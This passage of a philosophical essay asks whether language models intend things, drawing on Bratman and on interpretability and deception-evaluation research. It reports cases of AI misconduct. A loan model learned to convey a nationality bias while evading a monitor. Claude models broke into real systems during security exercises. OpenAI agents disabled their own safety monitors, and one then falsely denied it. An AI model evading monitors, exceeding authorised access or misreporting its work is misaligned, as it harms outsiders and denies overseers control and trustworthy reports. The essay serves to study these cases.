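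The weak point in Cappelen and Dever's argument is the step from acting to intending. Other bees use a honeybee's dance to find food, but Sellars's account explains the form of the dance without supposing that the bee intends anything. People also say that a cash machine "answered" when it displayed a balance. If "answers" covers cases like these, the observation that a language model answers questions is secure but doesn't establish that the model has intentions. If the word covers only what somebody does for a reason, the observation already assumes much of what Cappelen and Dever want to show. Their argument works best as a reason to treat intention as the default explanation for flexible behavior and then look for evidence against it.

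### Games and longer tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein looked for that kind of flexibility in economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to propose a more generous split if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its proposals, but it tended to ask for less as a responder if it had already played the proposer.

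Goldstein and Levinstein consider this suggestive but not decisive. The main difficulty is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behavior, whereas a system that pursues a goal should adopt different means to the same end. As possible replies, they suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. They recommend testing how far a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the wording changes.

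Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large job into parts, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a step fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it, which is close to what Bratman describes. Goldstein and Levinstein still give three reasons for doubt:

- The goals come from the user's prompt and not from the agent.
- Each session starts from nothing, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up.
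- Training, system prompts and users all shape an agent's conduct, and it may have a patchwork of competing tendencies with no clear order among them.

An intention can apparently come from someone else's instructions. An employee who books a room because her manager told her to still intends to book it. An intention doesn't seem to need to last long either, since Marta's intention to take her umbrella lasts one morning, and some agents now keep files from one session to the next. Inconsistency is a more serious problem. Bratman expects intentions to fit together, so an agent that wrote a plan to leave a file alone and then deleted it, without any change in its information, would lack something he considers central. Researchers can measure the proportion of tasks in which this happens, and it will differ from model to model.

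### Rhymes chosen in advance

Evidence from inside a network avoids the worry that a written plan might be only more text of the kind people write before they start work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". A model that dealt only with the next token might have begun the second line without preparing an ending and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

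The researchers instead found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although that word doesn't rhyme with the first line. The activity for the last word therefore helped determine the words before it.

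This resembles one part of what Bratman describes, in which a settled end shapes the choice of means. Other parts are missing or untested. Two candidate words were active at once, so the end was perhaps not fully settled. The plan covered only one line of verse, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep to it when given a pointless reason to change. The same study also bears on Anscombe's test. When the model added two numbers, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When it was asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

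Not every model plans this way. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues gave the same poetry task to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, and found that it improvised its rhymes. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. Two models can produce equally good couplets even if only one planned the rhyme. A representationalist will think this difference is important, and a dispositionalist can agree, provided that it shows in what the models would do under other conditions.

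### Reflex and strategy in deception

Evaluators face the question of intention most directly when a model produces something false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives birds just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled. Only this last kind is strategic deception, which is what worries people who fear that AI systems will hide their aims.

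Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. It summarises each application, and a second copy of the model reads the summary and decides. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which conveyed the bias without triggering the penalty. It might be hiding the bias on purpose, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, with no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they don't consider the question settled.

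More summaries of the same kind won't help. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and observing whether its conduct changes to suit. For the loan model, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What the researchers tell the model | If it has a reflex | If it is hiding the bias on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is off | The harsh wording continues | It may mention nationality openly |
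| The monitor now checks for harsh wording too | The harsh wording continues | It looks for a subtler signal |
| The second copy will read only the applicant's income | The harsh wording continues | It drops the wording, or alters the income |

A behavior can be both trained and intended, since strategic deception would also be a product of training. Whether the behavior is intended depends on whether training produced a fixed response or a flexible one that varies with what others will come to believe.

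These tests are harder to run than they look in the table, because a new prompt may also lead the model to write fiction or change what it believes. In one test of honesty, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents, and the President asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction. If it was, it wasn't lying, just as a novelist isn't lying when a character does. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to get it to stop claiming so. They suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case its false statements about itself were honest.

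A user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about a virus, claimed that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user. On Bratman's account, intending something leads a person to adopt the means it requires, so someone who intended to deceive would also have intended to keep quiet about it. However, a less able model might form the aim of deceiving but fail to suppress the explanation.

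Smith and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to missing information about goals. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. They are often unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals. A chain of thought that states an aim to mislead someone is good evidence of that aim at present, but models don't always write down what drives their output, and later models may do so less. Agents provide more evidence than chatbots because an agent's actions can contradict its reports.

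### The companies' own descriptions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts included a false statement that the models had no internet access. Anthropic described the misconduct as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Calling someone reckless normally implies that she was pursuing something and disregarded a risk, not that she wanted the harm. Anthropic explains the word in one place as a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, and in another as a propensity to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. The only mental term in the second explanation is "trying".

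In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims about belief based on what the models wrote. Its researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real didn't meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. If it had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, the weaker evidence should have made more difference. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its conduct depended at least partly on whether the target seemed to be allowed.

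These results fit an intention to complete the exercise, and Anthropic reports no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. They don't suggest that the models sought to harm outsiders for its own sake. Claude Mythos 5 seems to have shown too much of the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman describes, since it carried on where a reasonable agent would have stopped to think again.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents switched off or removed safety monitoring during internal coding jobs in October, and that one of them then told a programmer it had not done so. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) is true on either explanation,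 but many readers will take it to mean that the agents wanted to escape notice.

Bratman's bomber example suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. One agent disabled the security alerts while under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. If the alerts went out through that app, the agent may have disabled them to obey the instructions, with the loss of monitoring only a side effect. In that case, it should leave on alerts that go out another way, while an agent trying to avoid monitoring would disable those too. The other agent's denial needs a separate test, since it could have been a deception or a mistaken report of its own work.

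### Risky agents without intentions

Courts can't always wait for such experiments, and many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot with no mental states falsely claims that a politician committed crimes, there may be nobody who meets that condition. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability this way.

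Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies, both of which the law already uses for people and corporations. Courts can ascribe intentions to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they can apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. In either case, the people and companies that design and use the program are responsible for it. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot that invented the crimes like a defectively designed product, and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. They argue that a company shouldn't owe its customers less care just because it replaced a human agent with a program.

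To protect liberty, the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind. People who feared being sued for every honest mistake might stop speaking about public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to programs, which have no political liberty to lose and don't censor themselves out of fear.

They wrote in 2024 that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", don't have intentions as humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite newer evidence that agents persist in their goals and form strategies, and set out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They don't think this requires making AI systems legal persons.

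Ayres and Balkin's proposal would still work if their premise about intentions were false, because neither remedy depends on it. The presumption that foreseeable consequences are intended removes Bratman's distinction between the two pilots, since both could foresee the deaths at the school. It would also treat the OpenAI agent that disabled the alerts as intending the loss of monitoring, if that loss was foreseeable, whether the agent was evading the monitor or only obeying an instruction to send no messages.
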